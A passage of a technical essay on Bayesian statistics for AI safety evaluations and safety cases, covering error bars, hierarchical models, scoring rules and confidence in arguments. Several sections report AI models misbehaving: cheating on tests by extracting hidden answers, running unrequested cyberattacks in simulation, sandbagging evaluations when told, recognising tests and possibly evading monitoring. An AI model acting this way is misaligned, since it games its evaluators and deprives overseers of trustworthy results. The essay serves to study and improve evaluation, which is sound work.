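Most published error bars for AI tests rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. The standard error of a failure rate is then √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n is the number of tests. If the model passes every test, r and the standard error are both 0. In the invented example, 0 failures in 300 tests would give an interval from 0 to 0, as if the model could never fail. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper limit is about 0.0099, nearly twice the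 regulator's limit.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often standard 95% confidence intervals miss the true success rate. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, with known true rates. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior were accurate, as were Wilson intervals, a frequentist method designed for proportions.

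Bowyer and colleagues then simulated questions that came in groups, such as several questions about the same passage of text, where one misreading is likely to cause several wrong answers. In small evaluations, the methods that treated the questions as independent gave inaccurate intervals, and so did the usual frequentist correction for grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size. The simulation favoured this method because they used the same model to generate the data and to analyse them. In further simulations with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals were generally no worse than the standard ones.

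In their model, each group t has its own rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate. For failures it can be written as

p_t ~ Beta(d × p, d × (1 − p)).

If d is large, all groups have nearly the same failure rate and the tests are almost independent, whereas if d is small, failures are concentrated in a few groups. Suppose the 300 clean tests in the invented example consist of 30 tasks with ten variations each. The next table shows how the conclusion depends on d, again with a uniform prior for p.

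| Relationship between variations of a task | Probability that the failure rate is below 0.005 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.78 |
| Partly dependent (d = 1) | 0.36 |
| Always the same result | 0.14 |

With d = 1, the average value in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a model that has failed one variation has about a 50% chance of failing the next. The 300 tests then provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones. A record with no failures does not directly show whether failures would come in groups, so the analyst has to choose d based on what is known about the test items or on the failures of earlier models. A regulator should ask for the reasons for that choice.

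### Hierarchical models of evaluation data

The hierarchical models that combined clinical trials in earlier sections can also represent groups of test items. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for this from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An analyst can nest repeated attempts within test items, items within subjects, and subjects within models, and get an interval at every level.

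Luettgau and colleagues give an example using test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions (83% to 85%). The average over all the questions is about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. They consider this an overestimate. Their hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about 65%, midway between the two subjects. For a safety case, the right weights depend on how people will use the system, so weighting the subjects equally would also need a justification.

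A second example tests whether the binomial likelihood used for (1 − p)^300 fits results from AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Four models attempted 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, generally ten times per task at each setting, producing 11,650 results. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial likelihood, which gives each task its own success rate, predicted the data better than a binomial one. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than trying a new task. These results measure ordinary task success, so developers would still have to check whether harmful failures follow the same pattern.

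*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) similarly distinguishes random variation from run to run from differences between tasks. Further runs of the same task reduce only the uncertainty from run-to-run variation. A developer that reports 2,000 tests should therefore also report how many different tasks they contain.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods. Those that ignored how results were grouped gave biased estimates, which could make AI models appear to differ when they did not. The cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results, gave estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning that were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as those from hierarchical Bayesian models. The paper also promotes the HiBayES software, so it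 is not a fully independent test of the hierarchical Bayesian method.

Researchers disagree about how few results are enough. Luettgau and colleagues claim that their model gives reliable estimates from fewer than 20 results per evaluation because it also uses results from related groups. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results. Sharing results between groups requires the groups to be exchangeable, which a handful of results can hardly confirm. If a developer has 12 results for the most dangerous category and hundreds for harmless ones, a hierarchical model could move the dangerous category's estimate towards a reassuring average.

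These researchers also differ on informative priors. Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing the results of past evaluations as priors for later ones, and using one model's results to predict those of another in the same family, but they have not tested either idea. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes another Bayesian evaluation method and allows reusing earlier evidence "when justified". Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that only the test results determine the error bars. They warn that informative priors give the best intervals only if the prior information is true, and that this information is usually unavailable or unreliable.

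### How scoring rules can change the result

A likelihood needs a count of failures, and evaluators may reasonably count them in different ways. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

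| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The choice of scoring rule changed the estimate more than 20-fold. The interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts only for chance variation in the results under the first rule, so it does not include the estimates from the other two. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of the prompt affects how often a model cheats, so different wording could also have changed the estimates.

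The cautious way to score cheating depends on the claim. If a developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous capability, counting cheating as failure makes the model look less capable, which strengthens the argument. If the developer claims that the model respects its operators' limits, each instance of cheating is a failure. A regulator therefore needs to fix the scoring rule and the success criterion for each claim before testing. The developer should also rescore its old results under the same rule before using them in a prior.

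METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In effect, METR used an informal prior, which largely determined the conclusion because METR's own measurement was so uncertain. That may have been sensible, but a formal analysis would have had to state how much weight it gave to the trend and to OpenAI's scores.

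### Whether successive versions are exchangeable

In September 2026, AISI reported how often three OpenAI models carried out a complete cyberattack that nobody had requested, in a simulation with no live systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

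A developer that pooled equal numbers of runs for GPT-5.5 and Sol would have expected an attack rate of about 3% for Astra. The observed rate was about nine times as high. From Sol to Astra alone, the odds of an attack rose about sixfold. If the previous model in the invented example had a true failure rate of 0.001, which matches its 2 failures in 2,000 tests, a sixfold increase in the odds would give the new model a rate of about 0.006, above the limit of 0.005. Full borrowing allows up to 3 failures in 300 tests, so the new model would still pass almost 90% of the time.

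AISI tested for one kind of failure in one simulated setting, so the sixfold increase is not a general estimate of how much versions differ. But it shows that a prior for the variation between versions should allow for changes of that size unless the developer has evidence against them.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It concludes that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developer intends. Both findings can be true, because the tasks and the counted failures were different. But a developer that used the 54,000 tasks to support the claim "the new version is no worse than the old one" would have been wrong about the failure that AISI measured. Reviewers therefore need to judge exchangeability separately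 for each kind of failure.

Capabilities can change even more abruptly. In December 2026, AISI published results for a simulated company network it had built as its hardest test of hacking ability. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it could finish, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. A prior based on Sol's record would have assigned almost zero probability to the Astra models' successes.

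Expert judgement did no better in this case. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast is partly excused by a configuration error that gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A prior based on the forecast would still have needed a substantial vague component to accommodate the results.

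### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a drug does not work better because a trial is under way. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. AISI called awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results for Astra, and OpenAI lists the same problem among the limitations of its own tests. Such awareness could lower the measured failure rate if a model avoids misbehaviour because it expects evaluators to be watching, or raise it if the model takes more risks because it thinks the situation is not real.

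The measurements are hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, counted how often models stated that they were being tested. Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.5, but it may have recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less often. Models can also hide their abilities. Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers told it to, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), though this does not show that it does so unprompted.

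A separate invented case shows how much a small doubt of this kind matters. Before testing, a regulator considers a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model never fails a test. An unsafe model fails 0.5% of tests, unless it always behaves well in tests, in which case the tests are uninformative. The regulator gives this a probability of 10%, whether the model is safe or not. After n clean tests, the probability that the model is unsafe is

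U / (1 + U), where U = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.995^n.

| Clean tests | Probability of unsafe, if tests are certainly informative | Probability of unsafe, with a 10% chance that they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 300 | 18% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 9.6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 9.1% |

The doubt makes little difference after 300 tests, which leave considerable uncertainty anyway. After 1,000 tests, it accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Even with unlimited clean tests, the probability of an unsafe model stays at 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The previous section found a similar limit for software whose test results might all repeat the first one.

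To be 95% confident that the model is safe, the regulator would need evidence that the chance of uninformative tests is below about 5%. For 99% confidence, that chance would have to be about 1%. The calculation also assumes that safe and unsafe models are equally likely to behave well only in tests. If unsafe models did so 20% of the time and safe ones never did, the overall chance would still be 10%, but the probability that the model is unsafe could not fall below about 17%.

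METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. If later models showed much less misconduct, METR might become more worried, since those models might have learned to evade detection. METR names three practices that help to reveal misconduct: OpenAI monitors how its staff use the model, shares incidents with METR, and avoids training the model on its written reasoning, because such training would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. According to METR, outside evaluators cannot use ordinary pre-release tests to check whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

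### Weak elicitation and adaptive misuse

Tests of dangerous capabilities can underestimate risk even if the model does not try to hide anything, because the results also depend on elicitation. This means getting a model to show what it can do, through good prompts, suitable tools and enough computing time. In the GAIA experiment, more reasoning effort improved the performance of OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty. It improved o1's performance on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones. Testing o3-mini only without reasoning would have underestimated its abilities.

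AISI describes its results for the simulated network as minimum capabilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists better supporting software, a larger budget, and a person guiding the model as changes that could improve performance. A failure to complete a dangerous task is therefore weaker evidence than a success. If evaluators bring out a capability only half as often as a skilled user could, 300 attempts without a success provide about as much evidence as 150 by that user. The developer needs to run experiments with different levels of effort to estimate this ratio. AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025.

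Deliberate misuse creates a further problem for the binomial likelihood, because attackers learn from their failures. If a safeguard fails in 0.5% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also change their methods after each failure and can share a successful method with others, after which the safeguard may fail nearly every time. The failure rate per test is therefore a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker.

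The effort needed to defeat the safeguards is a more useful measure. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its specialists needed to find a general way around them had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. A developer could use such results in a safety case to claim that its safeguards withstand a stated number of hours of skilled attack. The likelihood for that claim would describe the time until the first successful attack, and the developer would have to record every attack its testers abandoned as well as those that worked.

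### The gap between test and deployment

The tested system often differs from the one users will receive. In its test on the simulated network, AISI disabled the model's safeguards, which made attacks easier than they would be for the public. No security staff responded to the intrusion, either. In a separate AISI test that OpenAI describes, the models had live internet access but no explicit rules for using it. Some of these differences raise the measured risk compared with real use and others lower it, so a developer cannot assume that they cancel out.

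One way to include such a gap in the analysis is a bias parameter, an extra unknown quantity that represents the difference between two sets of data. The FDA discusses it for earlier trial data that may be systematically too favourable or unfavourable. For an AI system, the analyst could write

failure rate in use = k × failure rate in tests,

where k is the bias parameter. If k is 1, the tests are accurate. If k is 2, the system fails twice as often in use. The next table applies this to the invented example, with 0 failures in 300 tests and a uniform prior for the failure rate in tests.

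| Value of k | Probability that the failure rate in use is below 0.005 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.26 |

A developer might argue that k is 0.5 because it tested the model without the safeguards that users will face. The same 300 tests that gave a probability of 0.78 before would then be just enough to reach a pass mark of 0.95. A regulator who suspected that the tests were easier than real use might set k to 2 and conclude that the probability is barely above 0.5. If all four values of k were equally likely, the probability would be the average of the four results, about 0.63.

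The tests cannot show which value of k is right, because a failure rate of 0.002 in tests fits a rate in use of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.01 equally well, depending on k. The analyst's estimate of k therefore remains a prior judgement after testing. Some clinical trials have data that help with a similar problem. The FDA mentions GBM AGILE, a brain cancer trial that adds treatments over time and uses control patients who enrolled in different periods. Its model includes a term for changes in outcomes over time, which the control patients' results help to estimate. An AI developer has no comparable data from public use before the first release.

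Records of internal use could provide some information about k, if staff use the model for real work and the developer monitors what it does. Employees may give the model different tasks from the public and are less likely to attack its safeguards, so the developer would also have to defend the comparison between internal and public use. A multiplier also fails for a model that always behaves well in tests but might not in use, because its failure rate in tests is zero and multiplying by k leaves it at zero. The analyst has to give that possibility its own prior probability, as in the 10% case above.

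## From a test result to confidence in the whole safety case

If the developer in the invented example reaches a posterior probability of 0.95 that the new model's failure rate per test is below 0.005, it has supported only one of the claims the safety case needs. The others are that the tests resemble real use, the scoring catches harmful failures, the safeguards will stay switched on, and the developer has thought of every serious kind of harm. A regulator who approves the model relies on all these claims, and may be far less confident that all of them are true than that any one of them is.

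### Confidence in a claim and the risk it describes

A safety claim often contains a probability of harm, and an assessor's confidence in the claim is a separate probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sunshine, and past predictions of sunshine were wrong 1 time in 20. The prediction is about the weather, while the resulting 95% confidence is about how reliable such predictions are. In the invented example, the limit of 0.005 is about the model's behaviour, and the posterior probability of 0.95 is about the strength of the evidence.

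High confidence in a low limit does not guarantee a low overall risk, because it leaves open how bad the model is if the claim is false. If the model failed every time in the remaining 5% of cases, the probability of a failure on the next use could be as high as

0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.055,

which is 11 times the limit.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls a probability inside the claim "internal" and an assessor's belief in the claim "external". A developer has some choice about which to use to express uncertainty. It can make a strong claim, such as "the system poses no cyber risk", and accept that few people will be confident in it, or it can claim that the probability of damage above a stated sum is at most 1%, which is easier to support. Barrett and colleagues suggest that future safety cases try the second form, because the developer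 then has to justify the number within the case.

### Two rules for combining claims

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, all of which must be true, and an assessor has 0.95 confidence in each. If the claims are independent, the assessor can multiply:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

Claims in a safety case are rarely independent, since one overworked team may be responsible for several of them. The other simple rule adds up the doubts and holds however the claims are related. Each claim leaves a doubt of 0.05, so the confidence in all ten is at least

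1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50.

Ten claims at 0.95 are compatible with any overall confidence from 0.50 to 0.95. The confidence is 0.50 if no two of the claims can be false together, and 0.95 if the claims are always true or false together. (Barrett and colleagues write that the doubts add up exactly when they are independent, but this is a slip, because independent doubts give the 0.60 above.)

The assessor needs a confidence of 0.995 in each of the ten claims to guarantee 0.95 for the whole case. With a uniform prior, the invented model would have to pass 1,057 tests without a failure to reach 0.995, compared with 597 to reach 0.95. The extra tests would not raise confidence in the other nine claims.

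### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even a complete set of claims can rest on a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound).

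In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The probability of catastrophe is then just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

The same correction applies to the objective that Buhl and colleagues sketched for a large language model, a yearly probability of mass death below 1 in 10 million. Suppose a safety case reaches exactly that figure, the regulator sees a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and the yearly probability would then be 1 in 1,000. The result is

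0.0000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the objective. The correction matters much less for ordinary limits. If an argument gives a failure rate of 0.002, and the rate would be 0.02 if the argument were flawed, a 1% chance of a flaw raises the estimate only to 0.0022.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. To make P(sound) easier to estimate, they split it into three parts:

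P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct).

In the invented example, the theory is that behaviour in tests reveals behaviour in use. The model is the binomial likelihood and the prior, and the calculation is the code that produces the posterior. A developer could get the model right and still be wrong about the theory.

One objection is that extra uncertainty might lower the risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that it might in general, but when the stated probability is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that no argument is ever certainly sound, so the correction makes every case hopeless. They answer that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If two arguments each give a risk of 1 in 10 million and each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.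 The corrected risk falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 2 in 10 million. This requires the arguments to be actually independent, and a case about the model's abilities and a case about its safeguards may both depend on the same testers' skill.

The probability of harm if the argument is unsound is the hardest number to find, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to know it accurately. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that an argument is too weak to support a claimed risk of 1 in 10 million than for estimating the true risk.

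### How Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method of the same name for building and judging the safety cases of systems that include machine learning. Assessors first check that each step of the argument follows logically from the evidence and claims below it. They then search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step between them. Finally, they judge whether the doubts that remain are small enough to accept. Any calculation of overall confidence comes after the logical check.

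The method also asks how much each piece of evidence contributes. A high posterior does not answer this, because the prior may already have been high. With full borrowing, for example, the invented model's 300 clean tests raised the probability only from 0.997 to 0.999. Philosophers have developed confirmation measures to separate the contribution of the evidence from the prior. One that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how probable the evidence E is if the claim C is true and if it is false:

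[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)].

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that is about as likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim. In the smoke alarm example, two working alarms have a probability of 0.81 if the batch is sound and 0.25 if it is faulty, so the measure is

(0.81 − 0.25) / (0.81 + 0.25) ≈ 0.53.

The posterior probability of a sound batch was 93%, 76% or 45%, depending on which supplier records the inspector used. The measure was 0.53 in all three cases.

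The separation is less clean for a failure rate, because "the rate is above 0.005" covers many possible rates and the prior determines which of them are plausible. For the 300 clean tests, the confirmation measure is over 0.99 with the uniform prior but only 0.56 with full borrowing. The uniform prior implies that an unsafe model would usually fail a large share of its tests, so 300 tests would almost certainly expose it. With full borrowing, an unsafe model would probably be only just over the limit, and 300 tests could easily miss it. A developer that reports a confirmation measure should therefore also state which failure rates it considered plausible for an unsafe model.

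Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the method with evidence from an earlier version of a system. Engineers want to show that a test oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct, is sound. The oracle performed well on the previous version, but the requirements have changed a little since then, and the old results would look the same whether or not the oracle handles the new requirements correctly. Without more information about the changes, the measure is zero. An AI developer that checked its automated scoring on the previous model has the same problem if the new model fails in new ways.

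Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on these measures in most cases. They think that assessors benefit mainly from asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, and that answers such as "low" or "high" are usually enough.

### The cyber-misuse study

Barrett and colleagues tried out Assurance 2.0 on an AI safety case, starting from a published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support it: the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

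Barrett and colleagues expanded part of the argument for the second claim, using details they made up for illustration. Nobody can test a model for attacks that do not exist yet, so they argue that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. In a separate branch, they argue that no earlier attack of a new type caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, and that an attack using AI would not either. They also attached two defeaters: new kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks in the past, and managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure.

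To put probabilities on doubts like these, the researchers adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They had no human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Each instance played one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The researchers stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. In calculating the final figure, they gave more weight to instances whose answers had stayed consistent.

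They first tried the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely, even though the human forecasters had access to later news. Calibration is only part of accuracy, since a forecaster who gave every question the average rate would be well calibrated but couldn't tell which events were more likely.

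The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the template would prove justified. Seven estimates were between 62% and 73%, including 71% for "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" and 67% for developers having incentives not to shut a system down. The eighth estimate was 19%, for the possibility that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, the additional training that evaluators use to bring out hidden abilities. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

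Barrett and colleagues regard this repeatability as an advantage over human panels. But 50 copies of one model learned from the same data and can repeat the same error, so close agreement between runs is weak evidence that the estimates are right. Several of the defeaters are also too vague for anyone to check later. For example, it is unclear what would count as cyber risks outpacing monitoring.

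The study did not use the panel's estimates to calculate the overall confidence. It used hypothetical figures for the seven-day argument instead:

| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence that the evidence applies | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
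| The developer takes the system offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The argument also assumes that no time is lost between these steps, and the study assigns this assumption a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying all seven figures gives about 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the other rule gives no guarantee. To reach 0.95 overall, each of the seven figures would have to be about 0.993, and this argument is only one small part of a full safety case.

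Barrett and colleagues conclude that such high confidence would be very hard to justify for claims about future attacks and managers' future decisions. They expect overall confidence in a complete case could easily fall to zero. They still recommend the process because it makes developers state hidden assumptions and look for reasons to doubt them. The figures can also help a developer decide what to investigate first. If the developer disproved the doubt about slow detection, raising that figure from 0.6 to 0.85, overall confidence would rise from 0.17 to 0.25. Disproving the doubt about shutdowns would raise it only to 0.20. For the decision itself, Barrett and colleagues think a detailed shared understanding between developer and regulator is a more realistic goal than a trusted number.

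### Counterexamples and favourable evidence that lowers confidence

Other researchers had doubted such numbers earlier. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report that they followed with a journal article in 2017. Most of the techniques used either Bayesian networks, which link uncertain claims by conditional probabilities, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. Their inventors had usually shown only that one worked example gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then looked for similar inputs that gave an implausible answer. They found such inputs for 9 of the 12 techniques, and only two of the techniques had been assessed empirically at all.

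A counterexample shows that a technique can go wrong, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway accept that a flawed technique might still do better on average than the alternatives, but they argue that its supporters would have to show this with controlled experiments or historical studies before a regulator relied on it to approve a critical system. Safety engineers seem to share their caution. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of quantified confidence and one a positive view.

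Combining evidence can also produce correct results that look wrong. In 2007 Littlewood and Wright found that adding favourable evidence to an argument can lower confidence in its conclusion. This can also happen in a separate, invented case, where a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and an automated grader scores its tests. If the grader works, a safe model completes a series of tests with no recorded failures only 70% of the time, because the grader sometimes flags harmless answers. An unsafe model does so 10% of the time. There is a 10% chance that the grader is broken and never records a failure.

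| Series without a recorded failure | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.76 |

Any one of these series would raise confidence in the model by itself, but the third makes a broken grader so much more likely that it lowers confidence instead. Salako and Zhao found a similar rise and fall in confidence for tests whose results might repeat one another. Neither simple combination rule would reveal the problem, because both take the confidence in each claim as given. The developer can solve it by having the grader score some known failures. If this showed that the grader worked, three clean series would raise the probability that the model is safe to 0.997.

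### The case for numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that words can mislead decision-makers as badly as numbers do. Before the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. By contrast, before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the rubber seals in cold weather. They conclude that numbers are useful when assessors have good grounds for them and have already checked the argument's logic. Assessors can then see which claims the conclusion depends on most, compare two versions of an argument, and decide how much assurance a less dangerous system needs.

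Since December 2025, they have also stopped recommending the two simple rules for general use. The rules almost always give a very low figure for a large argument, whatever its structure. A developer that divides its argument into more steps and admits a doubt about each will get a lower figure than one that hides the same doubts in a few broad claims. The rules also treat alternative lines of support as if all of them were necessary. If two independent arguments each have a 0.9 probability of being sound and either would be enough, the confidence is 0.99, but multiplication gives 0.81.

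The new method uses different formulas for different relationships between claims, such as when tests and code analysis remove different concerns about the same software. Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it. If they are right, this removes one objection, but the method still needs the experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for. It also does not help the seven-day argument, which needs every step to succeed.

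### What AI safety cases can take from established practice

Feakins and colleagues base confidence on how hazards are managed. They accept arguments without numbers, and expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for AI systems because their behaviour is so uncertain. In established practice, as they describe it, a company identifies hazards, removes those it can, and reduces the probability or severity of the rest. It records what it has done about each one in a hazard log. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulators expect companies to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

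They also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it supports the claim of no risk from new attacks with evidence alone, with no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues supplied such an argument, but then met a problem that a hazard log would not solve. Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of each remaining risk, and nobody can say how likely or harmful an unknown type of attack would be. They suggest relying more on the ability of the systems under attack to withstand damage and recover.

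Conclusions about AI may also be weaker because many of the existing systems that developers use for comparison lack formal certification, as Lee and colleagues point out. An argument from such a comparison is inductive, so it conflicts with the preference in Assurance 2.0 for steps that guarantee their conclusions.

A regulator can still adopt the practice of assigning each remaining doubt to someone. In the invented example, the log could record the doubt about whether the scoring catches every harmful failure, the checks the developer ran on the scoring, and the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk. The regulator could then question that manager's decision without first agreeing on a probability.

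## How a prior proposed by an interested developer can be checked

A developer knows its model well, which is a reason to let it propose the prior, but it also has an interest in approval, so the proposal should be checked. The check should cover how the developer chose its tests as well as whether its statements are true, because a developer can report every result truthfully and still improve its chances by choosing which tests to run.

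### How an honest test can steer a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both believe that a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, but must by law report the full outcome.

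An investigation that always found the truth would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with a less accurate one, which incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 out of 7 innocent ones:

| | Defendants | Incriminated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. Half of her convictions are wrong, even though she knows how the investigation works and applies Bayes' theorem correctly.

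A developer could design a safety test in the same way, so that every safe model passes and some unsafe ones do too. Let π be the regulator's prior probability that a model is safe, and c the pass mark, with π below c. The developer can let unsafe models pass with a probability of up to

π(1 − c) / [c(1 − π)],

and the total share of models that pass is then π/c. For the prosecutor this is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A strict pass mark leaves much less room. If 70% of models are safe and the pass mark is 0.95, the developer can raise the approval rate from 70% to about 74% at most, and only 5% of the approved models are unsafe.

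A developer that can also influence the prior gains much more. Suppose it convinces the regulator that 90% of models are safe when the true share is 70%. It can then use a test that 47% of unsafe models pass, and the regulator will still calculate a 0.95 posterior probability of safety for every model that passes, but 17% of the approved models will be unsafe. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* studies persuasion between parties with different priors. In one of its examples, a politician gains nothing from designing an experiment if she and the official she wants to persuade share a prior, but she can gain from one if their priors differ.

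A manufacturer can plan its tests around approval without acting in bad faith. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, calculate the best testing schedule for manufacturers of systems such as self-driving cars. In their model, a manufacturer is rewarded when the posterior confidence in its car reaches the required level and penalized for each hazardous event during testing. The prior affects how much testing the car needs, so a manufacturer that plans this way also has an interest in the prior.

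### Test standards for applicants with private knowledge

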